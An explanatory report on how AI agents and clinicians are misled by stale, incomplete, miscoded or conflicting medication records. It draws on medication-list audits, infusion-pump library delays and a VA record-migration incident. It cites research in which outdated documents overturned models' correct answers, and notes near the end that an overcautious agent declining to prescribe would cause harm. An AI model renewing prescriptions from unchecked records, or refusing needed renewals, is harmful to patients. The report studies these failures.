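# When AI agents act on outdated or incomplete records: evidence from medication safety

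## How an agent uses records, and how a record can mislead it

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that can answer questions and take actions such as searching a database, sending a message or placing an order. A language model's training data stops at some date and doesn't include a particular patient's chart, so many agents look up facts before they act. A retrieval-grounded agent bases its decisions and actions on the records or documents it fetches. It can repeat its source accurately and still do harm if the source is outdated or is missing important information.

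Doctors and pharmacists know this failure well because they have always acted on lists that somebody else wrote earlier. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of healthcare agents published between October 2023 and June 2025. About 76% of the agents could fully draw on outside knowledge, but about 98% had no way of handling drift, meaning change over time in the data or conditions an agent works with.

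### Medication records

A medication list records what a patient is supposed to be taking, which may differ from what the patient takes. The source of the list matters. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* describes some lists that show what pharmacies dispensed and others that software compiles from doctors' orders alone. Neither kind shows whether the patient took the medication, so staff still have to ask.

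HL7 is the organization behind FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data. HL7's *Resource MedicationStatement* describes separate types of record for ordering a drug, dispensing it and taking it. A fourth type, the medication statement, holds somebody's report that the patient takes the drug, which may be based only on the patient's memory or the label on a bottle.

Medication reconciliation means comparing a patient's medication lists with each other and with the patient's own account, then resolving the differences. Bastola, Tcheng and colleagues (2025), in *Framework for Improving Patient Safety*, treat the patient as the "source of truth" about what the patient takes. They add that in a routine office visit, reconciliation depends on the clinician, who has the least time for it.

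A formulary is a list of the drugs that a hospital stocks or an insurer covers, with conditions on their use. Clinical decision support is software that applies rules or models to patient data to advise or warn clinicians, for instance when two drugs interact badly. It relies on the same records that people use. *Potential Drug-Related Problems in Pediatric Patients* reports that pharmacy software in Sweden raises irrelevant alerts partly because the prescription list it reads contains many errors and drugs that are no longer current.

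### One renewal, step by step

Mrs. Lind, an invented patient, is 82 and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots and strokes. She takes apixaban, a blood thinner. Too little raises her risk of stroke, and too much can make her bleed. Her clinic uses an agent to handle prescription renewals.

Her request arrives through the clinic's website on March 8. She says she is nearly out of her blood thinner and would like more, but she doesn't give the drug's name or dose. The agent works out what information it needs, then searches the clinic's record for blood thinner orders, allergies and recent kidney tests, and the insurer's formulary for coverage. It finds a January 12 order for apixaban, 5 mg twice a day, a normal kidney result and a formulary entry showing that the drug is covered. The allergy search returns nothing. The agent decides that the drug is current,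 that the refill is due and that there is no reason to withhold it. It writes an order for another 90 days at 5 mg twice a day and sends it to the pharmacy.

*AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) describes this pattern as a loop in which the model identifies the facts it is missing, queries an external source, reads the results and revises its plan. An agent may repeat the loop several times before it acts, for example by searching again if it found no kidney test. The output of one loop can also become the input to another. Once the agent writes its order, the clinic's record has a new entry, dated March, for the January dose of 5 mg twice a day, and whoever checks the record next will find that entry.

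### Four ways the record can mislead

Suppose that on March 3 a cardiologist at another hospital halved Mrs. Lind's dose to 2.5 mg because she had lost weight. The January order is now a stale record, meaning that it was correct when the doctor wrote it but circumstances have since changed. An agent can't tell this from the order's wording, because a current order would look the same apart from one number. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) uses similar test sets, in which the old and current versions of a fact differ only in the changed value and no label such as "deprecated" marks the old one. Removing such a label from an earlier test lowered the accuracy of the comparison systems by up to 14 points, which shows that they had been relying partly on a label that real prescriptions seldom have.

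Or suppose the dose is still right, but Mrs. Lind has begun taking over-the-counter ibuprofen for her knees. Taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner raises the risk of bleeding. The record is incomplete because it has a gap, meaning information that exists or that the decision needs but that the agent did not receive. Some gaps occur because systems are not connected. When Bastola and colleagues built a prototype medication-list app on FHIR, they found no FHIR connection for pharmacy dispensing data. An agent with the same access could not tell whether Mrs. Lind had collected her last refill.

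Records can also carry the wrong code. The same prototype depended on codes. The order came back with a nonstandard drug name, so the app had to request the drug's code in RxNorm, a standard US vocabulary of medicines, and use it to look up the proper name and available doses. If Mrs. Lind's clinic had entered her new prescription as one tablet twice a day but attached the code for the 5 mg tablet, an agent that followed the code would order twice what the cardiologist wanted. In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) collected nine real cases involving one kind of coded information, the route by which a drug enters the body. Some produced false alarms, and in others a warning that should have appeared did not.

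Finally, two records can conflict. The agent searches both the hospital's system and the clinic's, and finds two active orders, one for 5 mg and one for 2.5 mg. Finnish doctors describe this problem in *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care*. When they stopped or changed a drug in the clinic's record, the change did not pass automatically to the national Prescription Centre, and changes there did not pass back. They considered neither list reliable.

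The cardiologist's change on March 3 caused both the conflict and the stale order. Whether the agent finds the conflict or just the stale order depends only on how widely it searches. Finding the conflict is better because it gives the agent evidence that something is wrong, which the stale order alone does not.

### Why a match with the source proves little

People often check an AI system's answer by comparing it with the source. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines this check. The system produces a statement *s* and points to a part *P* of its sources. The statement passes if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*."

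The statement *s*, "Mrs. Lind takes apixaban, 5 mg twice a day," can pass in all four cases. If the January order is stale, *s* still passes because the order lists 5 mg. The ibuprofen makes no difference, because *s* is about apixaban and the order supports it. If the tablet is miscoded, *s* passes because it matches the code. If the records conflict, *s* can still pass because the system chooses *P*, and the agent can cite only the clinic's order, which supports *s*.

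Rashkin and colleagues assume that the source is a sound reference and leave its quality to other measures, so this is not a defect in their definition. Later work keeps the same separation. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of agents that answer questions about a business, scores correctness (whether the response contains the expected answer) separately from faithfulness (whether the available evidence supports its claims). *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) notes that a wrong answer can carry a correct citation when the cited document is false. *MAM-AI* (2026) tested a question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar on 2,989 questions. Its faithfulness test counted contradictions of the guideline and additions to it, but deliberately did not count omissions. That rule is sensible for testing whether a model invents things, but it would not catch the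 ibuprofen case.

An order can also rest on an assumption that it doesn't state. Mrs. Lind's renewal relies on the dangerous assumption that nothing has changed since January, but the order form has no line for it. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, found this problem in agents that store facts about their users. A check that starts from the draft answer examines what the draft contains, so it can miss an outdated assumption, which usually goes unstated. When Sun and He started from the stored facts and checked the draft against them, their score on a test of 400 scenarios rose modestly, from 0.686 to 0.736.

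An agent can even cause harm by following a record faithfully. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave models questions they could already answer correctly, along with a genuine but outdated document. The document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. A clinic would very likely give its agent the same instruction, with good reason, because it wouldn't want the agent to prescribe from memory.

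### Three dates

Every fact in a record has a date when it became true, a date when somebody recorded it, and a date when the agent fetched it. Mrs. Lind's dose changed on March 3. Suppose the hospital's letter was slow to reach her clinic, and a clerk didn't enter the new dose until March 9. The agent fetched her list on March 8, so it would have seen the old dose.

If the agent also writes the order on March 8, reading the clinic's record more carefully will not prevent the error, because the new dose is not there yet. The agent would have to look somewhere else or ask someone. If the order instead waits in a queue until March 10, and the agent then works from the copy it saved two days earlier, the right dose is already in the record. The agent can find it by re-reading, which means fetching the record again when it acts instead of relying on a stored copy or summary. Both cases produce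 the same wrong order but need different remedies, so it helps to know which two dates differ.

Health records have fields for the first two dates, though they may be blank. HL7's medication statement has one for when the patient took the drug and an optional one for when someone reported it. Servers also stamp each record with a last-updated time, which athenahealth's *Implementation Guide* defines as the time when the version last changed. That stamp is easy to misread, because a clerk who corrects a spelling mistake in the January order could give it a March stamp without anyone having looked at the dose.

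The fetch date is often missing. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested AI search services from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, and only Anthropic's replies included the time the service fetched each page. For the other services, the researchers could not confidently tell a stale answer from one that was simply wrong.

An agent may have the relevant dates and still not use them. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 pieces of official advice that a later source had replaced, and showed models the same text at two dates, one before the replacement and one after. Changing only the date had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the advice stopped applying, the larger Qwen model changed its answer as required in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Mrs. Lind's January order has a start date, but the agent needs an end date, which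 nobody could have supplied on January 12.

### "None" and "unknown"

The agent's search for allergies returned nothing. That might mean Mrs. Lind has no allergies, or that nobody ever asked her. The difference may not matter much for a plain renewal, since she has been taking apixaban for months. But if her insurer drops apixaban from its formulary and the agent has to pick another blood thinner, it could pick one that gave her hives years ago.

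Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, described the closed-world assumption, under which a system that cannot prove a simple positive statement from its database takes the statement to be false. If the database has no entry for an allergy to the new drug, the system treats the patient as not allergic to it. Under the open-world assumption, the system accepts only answers that follow from the database, so whether the patient is allergic remains unknown.

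The closed-world assumption is reasonable for some lists. An insurer intends its formulary to be complete, so a drug that is not on it is not covered. But an allergy list is complete only if someone asked the right questions and wrote down the replies. *Toward Sensor-Based Context Aware Systems* therefore lets the designer choose between the closed-world and open-world assumptions for each set of rules.

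In *OWL model of clinical trial eligibility criteria compatible with partially-known information*, Dameron, Besana and colleagues (2013) looked at 286 prostate cancer cases at a French hospital and found that 58.64% of the values they needed were unknown. Software that treated unknown values as false rejected too many patients for clinical trials. With allergies, the same assumption makes software too permissive, because it treats an unknown allergy as no allergy and allows the drug.

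Record systems can distinguish "no known allergies" from missing information, but they do so in different ways. Oracle's *AllergyIntolerance*, a page of instructions for software that connects to its patient records, gives "no known allergies" its own code, while an empty reply means "not asked." An agent that does not know this will take an empty reply to mean that the patient has no known allergies. Version 1.1.0 of HL7's *International Patient Summary Implementation Guide* had separate codes for "no information about allergies" and "no known allergies." HL7 has removed that set of codes from version 2.0.0, and the working draft instead requires a reason, such as "unavailable" or "notasked," when the allergy section has no entries. NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, gives people writing in the chart three choices: "drug allergy," "none known" and "unable to ascertain."

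Even an explicit "no known allergy" entry can become outdated, because strictly it means that no one knew of an allergy on the day it was recorded. A sample "No Known Allergy" record from HL7 includes a recording date in August 2015 and a reference to the person who entered it. Oracle's system cancels such an entry when somebody adds an allergy, but the entry remains if nobody does.

### Abstaining, asking and deferring

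An agent that doubts its records has alternatives to writing the order. It can abstain, which means declining to answer or act on the evidence it has. It can ask for a specific piece of missing information before deciding. It can also defer, or escalate, which means passing the decision to a responsible person.

If the agent only abstains, Mrs. Lind still has no pills, and running out of a blood thinner is also dangerous for an 82-year-old with atrial fibrillation. If it asks, it might have her read out the strength printed on her newest bottle, and then make the decision itself. If it defers, it sends both orders to her doctor, who decides.

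Asking and deferring take other people's time. *Adaptive questionnaires for facilitating patient data entry in clinical decision support systems* lists the need to enter a lot of patient data among the reasons clinicians are slow to accept decision support. A clinic would soon switch off an agent that asked about everything, even if asking made it safer. Whether the agent asks, defers or goes ahead has to depend on what is missing and how much harm a wrong guess could do.

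## How often medication lists, formulary files and pump drug libraries are out of date

An agent that handles Mrs. Lind's renewal starts with whatever errors the clinic's records already contain. To measure how often such records are wrong, someone has to check medication lists with patients and formulary files with insurers. For the dose limits stored in a hospital's infusion pumps, they have to look up which version each pump was using.

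### Medication lists

For *Medication errors in primary health care records* (Säfholm, Bondesson and Modig, 2019), ten primary care centers in southern Sweden invited adults who had come in for a yearly check-up with a doctor on one day in May 2016. The study included 56 of the 76 patients invited. Two weeks later, a doctor training in family medicine telephoned each patient, went through what the patient was taking and compared the answers with the medication list in the center's electronic record.

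Nine of the 56 lists (16%) matched completely. The others contained 212 errors, an average of 3.8 across all 56 patients. The median was only 2, because a few lists with many errors, up to 16, raised the average. All the patients had just seen a doctor who could have corrected the list, and all said that nothing had changed since the visit.

The researchers counted any incorrect entry as an error, whether or not it could cause harm. The most common were the 85 dose errors, which included wrong doses, drugs listed for regular use that the patient took only when needed, and old prescriptions left beside newer ones for the same substance. Another 80 errors were listed drugs that the patient wasn't taking, and 47 were drugs the patient took that were missing from the list. The extra drugs and many of the dose errors look like outdated entries, while the 47 omissions left lists incomplete. An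 old prescription left beside a newer one also puts conflicting doses on the same list, one right and one wrong.

The 16% figure is a strict measure, because one wrong entry is enough to fail a whole list. An agent renewing a single drug is more likely than that to find a correct entry, though the study doesn't show how much more likely. Some of the mismatches may not be errors in the record, since a patient who misunderstood or ignored the doctor's instructions would also produce one, as Säfholm and colleagues acknowledge. On the other hand, they left out patients who had help with their medication from municipal home care or received their pills in machine-packed sachets, and those patients are probably frailer than average. Centers that were short of staff may also have declined to take part. The sample of 56 patients is small, but an earlier Swedish study that they cite got a similar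 result, with at least one discrepancy for eight patients in ten.

Mrs. Lind belongs to the groups whose lists were least accurate. Only one of the 18 patients aged 75 or older had a correct list, although with so few patients the difference from younger people could be due to chance. The evidence for an effect of seeing a second doctor is stronger. Lists for patients who also regularly saw a doctor outside the center had 5.0 errors on average, compared with 2.4 for patients who saw only their general practitioner.

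A case much like hers happened in Finland. Lohtaja, Schoultz and colleagues (2026), in *Factors contributing to medication safety incidents observed by community pharmacists*, analyzed 461 prescribing errors that pharmacists in three regions reported in 2022 and 2023. In one of them, a patient's medication list still showed apixaban 5 mg once a day instead of 2.5 mg. The patient's drugs came through automated dose dispensing, in which a machine packs each dose in advance, and for two months the patient received twice the right amount. The packed doses matched the list, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error. Lohtaja and colleagues do not report the patient's outcome.

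In another report, a doctor lowered a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but left the old prescription active. The patient took 5 grams a day and had severe diarrhea and nausea until the pharmacy stepped in. Failure to cancel an incorrect prescription came up 30 times in the reports, and unclear or outdated lists came up ten times. In 11 more cases, nobody had sent the updated list to the pharmacy that packed the doses.

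These counts can't serve as base rates, because reporting was voluntary and pharmacists could report only the errors they noticed. The reports are more useful for showing how people caught the errors. A mismatch between the prescription and the medication list alerted one pharmacy before the epilepsy drug clobazam was left out of a patient's packed doses, but the apixaban error lasted two months.

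An outdated list can also come back into use after someone has corrected it elsewhere. For *Following the (e-)Medication List From Pre-Admission to After Discharge at Norwegian Hospitals*, Nybakke (2025) spent about 130 hours observing staff in a hospital, nursing homes and home care services, and interviewed 32 health professionals. A junior doctor in the emergency room built each new patient's list from a national summary record, the electronic prescription system and the patient's own account. He trusted none of them alone and insisted on using all three.

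A hospital pharmacist explained that when doctors lacked information, they sometimes copied the medication list from the patient's last admission. The copied list showed neither its source nor its original date, so the pharmacist could not tell whether it was five days or a year old. Copying removes the date that might have warned the next reader and makes an old dose look as if it was recorded during the current admission.

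A nursing home doctor described patients returning from the hospital on drugs the home had stopped because they didn't agree with the patient. The hospital had worked from the list it made during the patient's first stay. Discharge reports could also be slow to arrive. One general practitioner typically received them two to four weeks after the patient had left the hospital, and sometimes waited three months. Nybakke observed and interviewed people rather than counting cases, so the study shows how outdated lists stay in use but not how often this happens.

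### Formulary files

Formulary information can go out of date because it is copied more than once before a doctor sees it. Otherwise, a formulary should be easier to keep current than a medication list, since insurers know what they cover. Traditionally, the insurer, or the pharmacy benefit manager that runs its drug coverage, writes the coverage rules into a file. A data company collects these files from many insurers, and the doctor's prescribing software loads them.

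Information can go missing or change at each step. Insurers have largely been free to choose which parts of the standard file to fill in, and they had to pay to publish it, so some plans supplied only part of the information or none. The files identify drugs by National Drug Code, a US product code. One drug may need dozens or even hundreds of entries, any of which can be wrong, as with the formulary-code error that disrupted a safety alert at a Boston hospital. Some prescribing software then merged an insurer's payment tiers into "preferred," "on formulary" and "off formulary," which hid differences in what patients would pay. The files also described coverage for a whole group of customers, so even a new file was wrong for a patient whose own plan differed from the group's.

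In the 2000s, field researchers visited eight small US practices before and about three months after the practices installed electronic prescribing. Before the installation, many people in the practices already ignored formulary information because it was complex and kept changing. Afterward, some doctors trusted the new system and used it regularly. Others had received wrong information from it, which made extra work for their staff, so they went back to letting the pharmacist find out what the insurer would pay for. That was sensible because the pharmacy saw the patient's actual coverage when it submitted the claim. An agent that reads only the formulary file would have the same information as the doctors, but without the bad experience that led some of them to doubt it.

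Since then, many US health systems have added real-time prescription benefit checks. When a prescriber picks a drug, the software queries the patient's benefit manager, which returns the estimated price at the chosen pharmacy, whether the insurer must approve the drug in advance, and any cheaper alternatives. This is a form of re-reading, and it avoids the group-level problem because the reply is specific to the patient.

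The query doesn't always get an answer. Fitts, Teare and Nelson (2024), in *Price transparency at the point of prescribing with real-time prescription benefits*, examined 2.1 million prescriptions written at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between March 2022 and March 2023. The system got a reply for 88% of them, and 77.9% of the replies included a price, so about 69% of all the prescriptions got a price. Some benefit managers don't take part, and some queries timed out. Vanderbilt's rates were still higher than those in an earlier study cited by Fitts and colleagues, in which between 8% and 60% of prescriptions at five medical centers got a result in the first three months.

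*Real-Time Prescription Benefit Tool Availability and Prescription Medication Fill Rates* (Ying, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) excluded 22.1% of nearly 1.4 million medication orders from 2021 at NYU Langone Health in New York because the patient or the benefit manager did not link to the benefit database. Even a live query depends on stored facts about who the patient is and who insures them. At Vanderbilt, staff check the patient's coverage at the start of a visit, and the software uses the result to decide where to send the query.

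These figures are three to five years old, and access has been spreading. Medicare's drug plans have had to offer real-time prescription benefit tools since 2021, but hospitals don't have to adopt them, as Klebanoff, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Real-Time Prescription Benefit Tool Adoption Among US Hospitals*. Ying and colleagues put adoption at two-thirds of hospitals. Sloan (2025) likewise reports in *Improving Access to Care Through Out-of-Pocket Price Transparency Policy* that clinicians at a third of US healthcare organizations have no access.

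A federal rule that took effect in October 2025 should narrow that gap. It comes from ASTP/ONC, the US government office that oversees the certification of health record software. According to ASTP/ONC's *HTI-4 Overview and Key Dates for Certification Program*, software certified for electronic prescribing must also be certified for real-time benefit checks after January 1, 2028. The stated purpose is to let prescribers and patients compare prices and find cheaper drugs. Certification means that the software can send the query, but a slow benefit manager may still not answer in time.

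The doctors in the eight practices often got wrong answers from the old files with no sign that they were wrong, whereas an agent using a live check more often gets a current answer or none. A missing answer is safer than a wrong one, as long as the agent doesn't infer from it that the drug is or isn't covered. It is less clear how often the answers are wrong, because the field researchers collected doctors' experiences without counting errors in the files, and the Vanderbilt and NYU researchers did not check the prices they received against what patients paid. No formulary study has yet done an equivalent of the Swedish telephone calls.

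### Pump drug libraries

The best measurements of staleness come from infusion pumps, because researchers can tell which version of the data a pump used for each infusion. A smart infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a programmed rate. It stores a drug library, a file of drugs and their dose limits, and raises an alert if a nurse programs a dose outside those limits. When the hospital revises the limits, it sends a new library to the pumps over its wireless network. A pump that hasn't installed the new library keeps checking doses against the old one.

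Hsu, Delaurentis and colleagues (2019), in *Unintended Patient Safety Risks Due to Wireless Smart Infusion Pump Library Update*, studied three hospitals in one US health system during 2015 and 2016. The system released 25 pump library updates, one every 28.8 days on average. After each release, it took at least 6 days for half the pumps to have the new library and at least 15 days for 80% to have it. About a fifth of the pumps could therefore still be using an old library more than halfway to the next update. A hospital could use figures like these to estimate the chance that a particular pump's library is out of date.

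In each of the three hospitals, nurses programmed at least 16% of infusions on pumps with outdated libraries. The effect depended on which limits had changed and in which direction. If a hospital raises a drug's maximum rate from 8 to 10 units an hour and a nurse programs 9, a pump with the old library gives a false alert. If the hospital instead lowers the maximum from 10 to 8, a pump with the old library accepts 9 without a warning.

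Hsu and colleagues compared the limits in each library with those in the one before to find false and missed alerts. They put the false alerts at 18%, 24.4% and 27% in the three hospitals. They found two missed alerts, both for high-risk drugs: propofol, a sedative and anesthetic, and potassium chloride, which can stop the heart if it enters the blood too fast. Neither case harmed the patient, according to AHRQ PSNet, the patient safety website of a US government health agency.

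The three hospitals had only two missed alerts in two years. An alert is missed when a limit has become stricter, the pump still has the old limit, and a nurse programs a dose between the two. The two cases show that this combination was rare in these hospitals, but they are much weaker evidence of how bad the result could have been. A single false alert is less dangerous than a missed one, but false alerts are far more common, and nurses who see many of them may start to dismiss the real ones.

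*Investigating Delays in Updates to Infusion Pump Drug Limit Libraries* (DeLaurentis, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) found that 31% of infusions at one hospital started with an outdated drug library, and that outdated libraries triggered 22.6% of all alerts. *Prevalence of wireless smart-pump drug library update delays* (DeLaurentis, Hsu and Bitan, 2018) covered 49 hospitals in 12 health systems and found delays in 11 of the systems. Median delays in those systems ranged from 22 to 192 days, and the longest delay was 661 days.

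Those last numbers describe the slowest pumps to update. The researchers measured from the day the hospital replaced a library to the last alert that the old library triggered on any pump, so one forgotten pump could produce a delay of many months while the rest of the fleet was current. A pump that ran an old library without raising an alert would not have been counted. The share of infusions that used old libraries is a better guide to what a typical patient experiences.

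### Why the pumps fell behind and nobody noticed

The infusion pumps in these studies could not install a drug library update without someone taking action. Hsu, DeLaurentis and colleagues (2019), in *Tracking the Progress of Wireless Infusion Pump Drug Library Updates*, followed BD Alaris pumps in two hospital systems and found that each pump had to go through two changes of status. Its status changed from old to "pending" when it received the new library but was not yet using it, and then to current when the installation finished.

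The first delay depended on how long a pump sat unused before somebody turned it on, and on how long it then stayed on, because a pump had to be on to receive the library. The second delay was shorter for pumps that staff used heavily. Half of a fleet became current in five to nine days on average. Pumps stored in a cupboard were therefore the most likely to be out of date, and staff are likely to use those when the ward is busy and the other pumps are taken.

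Western Health, an Australian hospital group, instructs staff in a notice to turn the pump on, allow two or three minutes for the download, until the Wi-Fi light stops flashing, and then switch the pump off. The new library becomes active only when somebody next switches the pump on and selects "new patient." Western Health asks staff to do this by hand for every pump in storage and to check that the new version number appears before they use the pump.

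Few pump users knew how drug libraries were updated. *Stakeholder perceptions of smart infusion pumps and drug library updates* (2019) reports a survey of 778 staff in five Indiana health systems, nine-tenths of them nurses. Most respondents (88%) considered drug libraries important for patient safety, but 36% weren't sure whether their hospital updated the libraries routinely. Fewer than 10% could identify the steps of an update, and only 18% knew that a pump could be switched on and still not have the latest library.

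The researchers thought the two-step process and the pumps' displays were partly to blame. The displays made the version number hard to find and didn't make it clear when an update was pending. A nurse who found the number would still have needed to know what the newest one was. An outdated pump accepted doses and raised alerts as usual, so a nurse had no reason to suspect that some of its limits were out of date. An agent that reads dose limits from a pump would have the same problem unless it could also read the pump's library version and compare it with the hospital's latest release.

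Some hospitals have made updates faster. Parkview Health typically updates 75% of its pumps within 72 hours, according to *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*. Staff then search for the rest, which may be in storage units, in ambulances or off-site. Olson and Bouchard (2024) report in *Optimizing the Smart Pump Drug Library Update Process* that activation rates at the University of Wisconsin's hospitals also improved after several changes to the process, but that getting every pump up to date promptly remained difficult. Updates can also depend on the people using the pumps. In Nova Scotia, the Technology-Enabled Practice Team told staff in *FK Agilia Smart Pump Drug Library Update* (2026) that the library due on April 17 would download only to pumps that were plugged in and connected to Wi-Fi, and that the user then had to accept it.

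According to that memo, the new library also restored the name of doxorubicin LP, a cancer drug, which the previous update had removed by mistake. A pump that had missed the previous update would still have had the name.

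## A missing prednisone order at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

An outdated pump library was correct when the hospital released it, but prescription data at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) became wrong or incomplete while moving from one record system to another. Doctors had entered the prescriptions correctly in the first system.

VA has been replacing its old record system, VistA, with one from Cerner, which Oracle bought in June 2022. A hospital in Spokane, Washington, switched first, on October 24, 2020, and four more sites followed in 2022. The other 166 medical centers still used VistA, so a veteran who moved or traveled could have prescriptions in both systems. Most of what is known about the resulting errors comes from *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), a report by VA's internal watchdog, the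 Office of Inspector General (OIG). Its inspectors interviewed staff and read charts and safety reports, but they accepted VA's patient counts without checking them.

### How a prescription reached the older system

VA gives every medication its own number, called a VA Unique Identifier. When a doctor at a site with the new system prescribes a drug, the system sends the prescription and this number to the Health Data Repository, a database that collects medications and allergies from all of VA's record systems. If a doctor at a VistA site later orders another drug for the patient, VistA fetches the numbers from the repository and checks the new order against them. It warns the doctor if the new drug interacts with one the patient already takes, if the patient is allergic to it, or if it duplicates an existing drug or drug class.

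The check therefore depends on a copy. The numbers are arbitrary, so no one can tell that a number is wrong just by looking at it.

Doctors at VistA sites could also find the same information in the Joint Longitudinal Viewer, a read-only application that displays records from both systems. At a February 2024 hearing, published as the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Electronic Health Record Modernization Deep Dive* (2025), Neil Evans, the acting head of VA's record modernization office, described the viewer's medication list as accurate. But someone had to open the viewer and read it, while the automatic checks used the repository.

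### Wrong numbers from mail-order prescriptions

About 80% of VA's outpatient medications come from its mail-order service, a group of seven automated pharmacies. The code that Oracle's software used to send data to the repository contained an error. When the mail-order service processed two or more prescriptions together before shipping them, the repository received wrong drug numbers, and different drugs ended up with the same number. The patients still got the right pills, and *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case* (2024) reported no mistakes by the mail-order staff.

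Suppose the service shipped a veteran's apixaban along with a skin cream, and both reached the repository under the cream's number. A doctor at a VistA site who ordered a strong anti-inflammatory drug would get no warning about bleeding, because VistA would check the new drug against the cream instead of apixaban. If a cream were recorded under apixaban's number, the doctor could get a bleeding warning for a patient who used only the cream.

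A false warning of this kind exposed the error. On March 31, 2023, a doctor at a VistA site prescribed a drug to a patient who had previously received care at one of the new sites, and VistA warned that the drug would interact with one the patient already took. Staff could see that the two drugs did not interact, but a missing warning would have been harder to notice. Later that day, VA's pharmacy data specialists and the repository's staff traced the warning to the duplicated numbers, and they alerted VA's leaders by evening. The repository had been receiving wrong numbers for 29 months by then.

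Oracle installed a software patch on April 7, one week after the discovery. Prescriptions processed from that day on had the right numbers, but the patch did not correct prescriptions already in the repository. Those belonged to about 120,000 patients, about 67,000 of whom had also received care and prescriptions at VistA sites, where a wrong number could affect a check.

VA first asked Oracle to send the data again, then withdrew the request in November 2023. Prescriptions at VA are generally valid for no more than a year, so the last of the affected ones would expire by April 7, 2024. Robert Silverman, who chaired the pharmacy council that made this decision, told the hearing that there was no process for resending the data or correcting it inside the repository. Building one would have taken about six months and diverted money and attention from other repairs. This argument was reasonable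 by November, because the correction would have arrived after the prescriptions expired. It was much weaker in April 2023, when the council began looking at the problem, because a six-month project could have been finished by the fall.

Meanwhile, VA's repository staff ran a recurring program that marked old entries inactive so that the safety checks would ignore them. The program marked entries inactive once they were 485 days old, so the last bad one would stay active until August 5, 2024. Mike Sicilia, an Oracle executive, testified that his company had delivered ten data files between May and November 2023 to correct the repository. His testimony is hard to reconcile with VA's written response to the inspectors two weeks later, which confirmed that the repository still held the wrong numbers from before the patch.

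### Changes that never reached the repository

The search for the cause turned up further problems. The technical specification for the connection covered dispensing a drug but not later events, such as a doctor stopping it or the prescription expiring. A drug that a doctor had stopped in the new system could therefore still appear active in VistA. Other prescriptions were missing or appeared twice, and allergy warnings could fail to appear or could appear for the wrong drug.

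VA's patient safety center described these problems to its staff on June 15, 2023, when no fix existed. VA could not tell whose records were wrong, so it counted everyone who might be affected, a total of about 250,000 patients. About 190,000 had received a prescription at a new site and 126,000 had an allergy on file there, with about 68,000 in both groups.

The larger figure counts people who could have been affected, many of whom may have had correct records or never visited a VistA site. The figure of 120,000 is better evidence of actual errors, but neither shows how many patients had wrong or missing warnings, or how many were harmed.

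### The prednisone order

In spring 2023, a veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder and a brain injury was about to enter a residential treatment program at a VistA site. The injury had left the patient's adrenal glands unable to make enough cortisol, a hormone the body needs to maintain blood pressure and blood sugar, so the patient took prednisone every day to replace it. Without enough cortisol, a person can faint, become confused or irritable, or even die.

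Four days before admission, a pharmacist at the VistA site reviewed the patient's medications with the patient, using the available computer data. The patient's spouse, who helped with medications and tasks that needed memory, did not take part. The data came from the new record system but lacked the most recent prednisone prescription, which was about a month old.

On the day of admission, a nurse practitioner reviewed the patient's medications again. Asked what they were for, the patient sometimes answered "I don't know." While entering the drugs, the nurse practitioner overrode a false interaction warning. The newest prednisone order was visible in the Joint Longitudinal Viewer but not in VistA. VistA showed only an older order, so it looked as if the patient had finished taking prednisone at least three months earlier, and the nurse practitioner did not order any.

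On the fifth day, the patient was by turns withdrawn and angry, and told a nurse, "I need more prednisone." The nurse replied that prednisone wasn't on the medication list. The patient explained that the adrenal condition required it for life, then grew anxious and felt faint. Lying in bed, the patient found the order on a cell phone but couldn't focus well enough to read it, and handed the phone to the nurse. The order was for two 5 mg tablets in the morning and one in the evening. Staff called an ambulance. The patient received prednisone at a local emergency room and returned to the program that evening with new prescriptions.

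At the hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Matt Rosendale, said it had taken the veteran five days to convince the staff. The inspectors' account reflects less badly on the staff, since the first request it mentions came on the fifth day. VA OIG links the episode to inaccurate medication data in general, and the missing prescription doesn't match the mail-order error, which changed a drug's number but did not remove the drug. This may be why Evans could testify that VA had found no harm "specifically related" to the interaction checks. His statement was also weak evidence that no such harm had occurred, because as of December 2023 a VA leader knew of no comprehensive plan to review the care of the patients involved.

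The record of the older prescription was accurate, but with the newer one missing, it wrongly suggested that the patient had finished the drug. If the list had shown no prednisone at all, the pharmacist might have wondered whether the list was complete. A finished prescription gave less reason for doubt, especially because doctors often prescribe prednisone for only a week or two. An agent that summarized the VistA record faithfully would very likely have reported the prednisone as completed.

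The second reconciliation added little protection because it relied on much the same data as the first. The patient could have supplied the missing fact, but had trouble with memory and, as far as the inspectors' account shows, did not mention prednisone at either review. The spouse or the viewer would have been a more independent source. The diagnosis was also a possible clue, because someone who needs lifelong cortisol replacement should have a current prescription for it. A pharmacist or an agent could check for that mismatch if the record they were reading included the diagnosis.

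VistA runs its automatic checks when someone orders a drug. The nurse practitioner's mistake was not ordering one, so the checks would not have helped even if every number in the repository had been right. Going without the drug was dangerous, as it was with Mrs. Lind's blood thinner, and a cautious agent that declined to prescribe a steroid without a current order would have made the same mistake.

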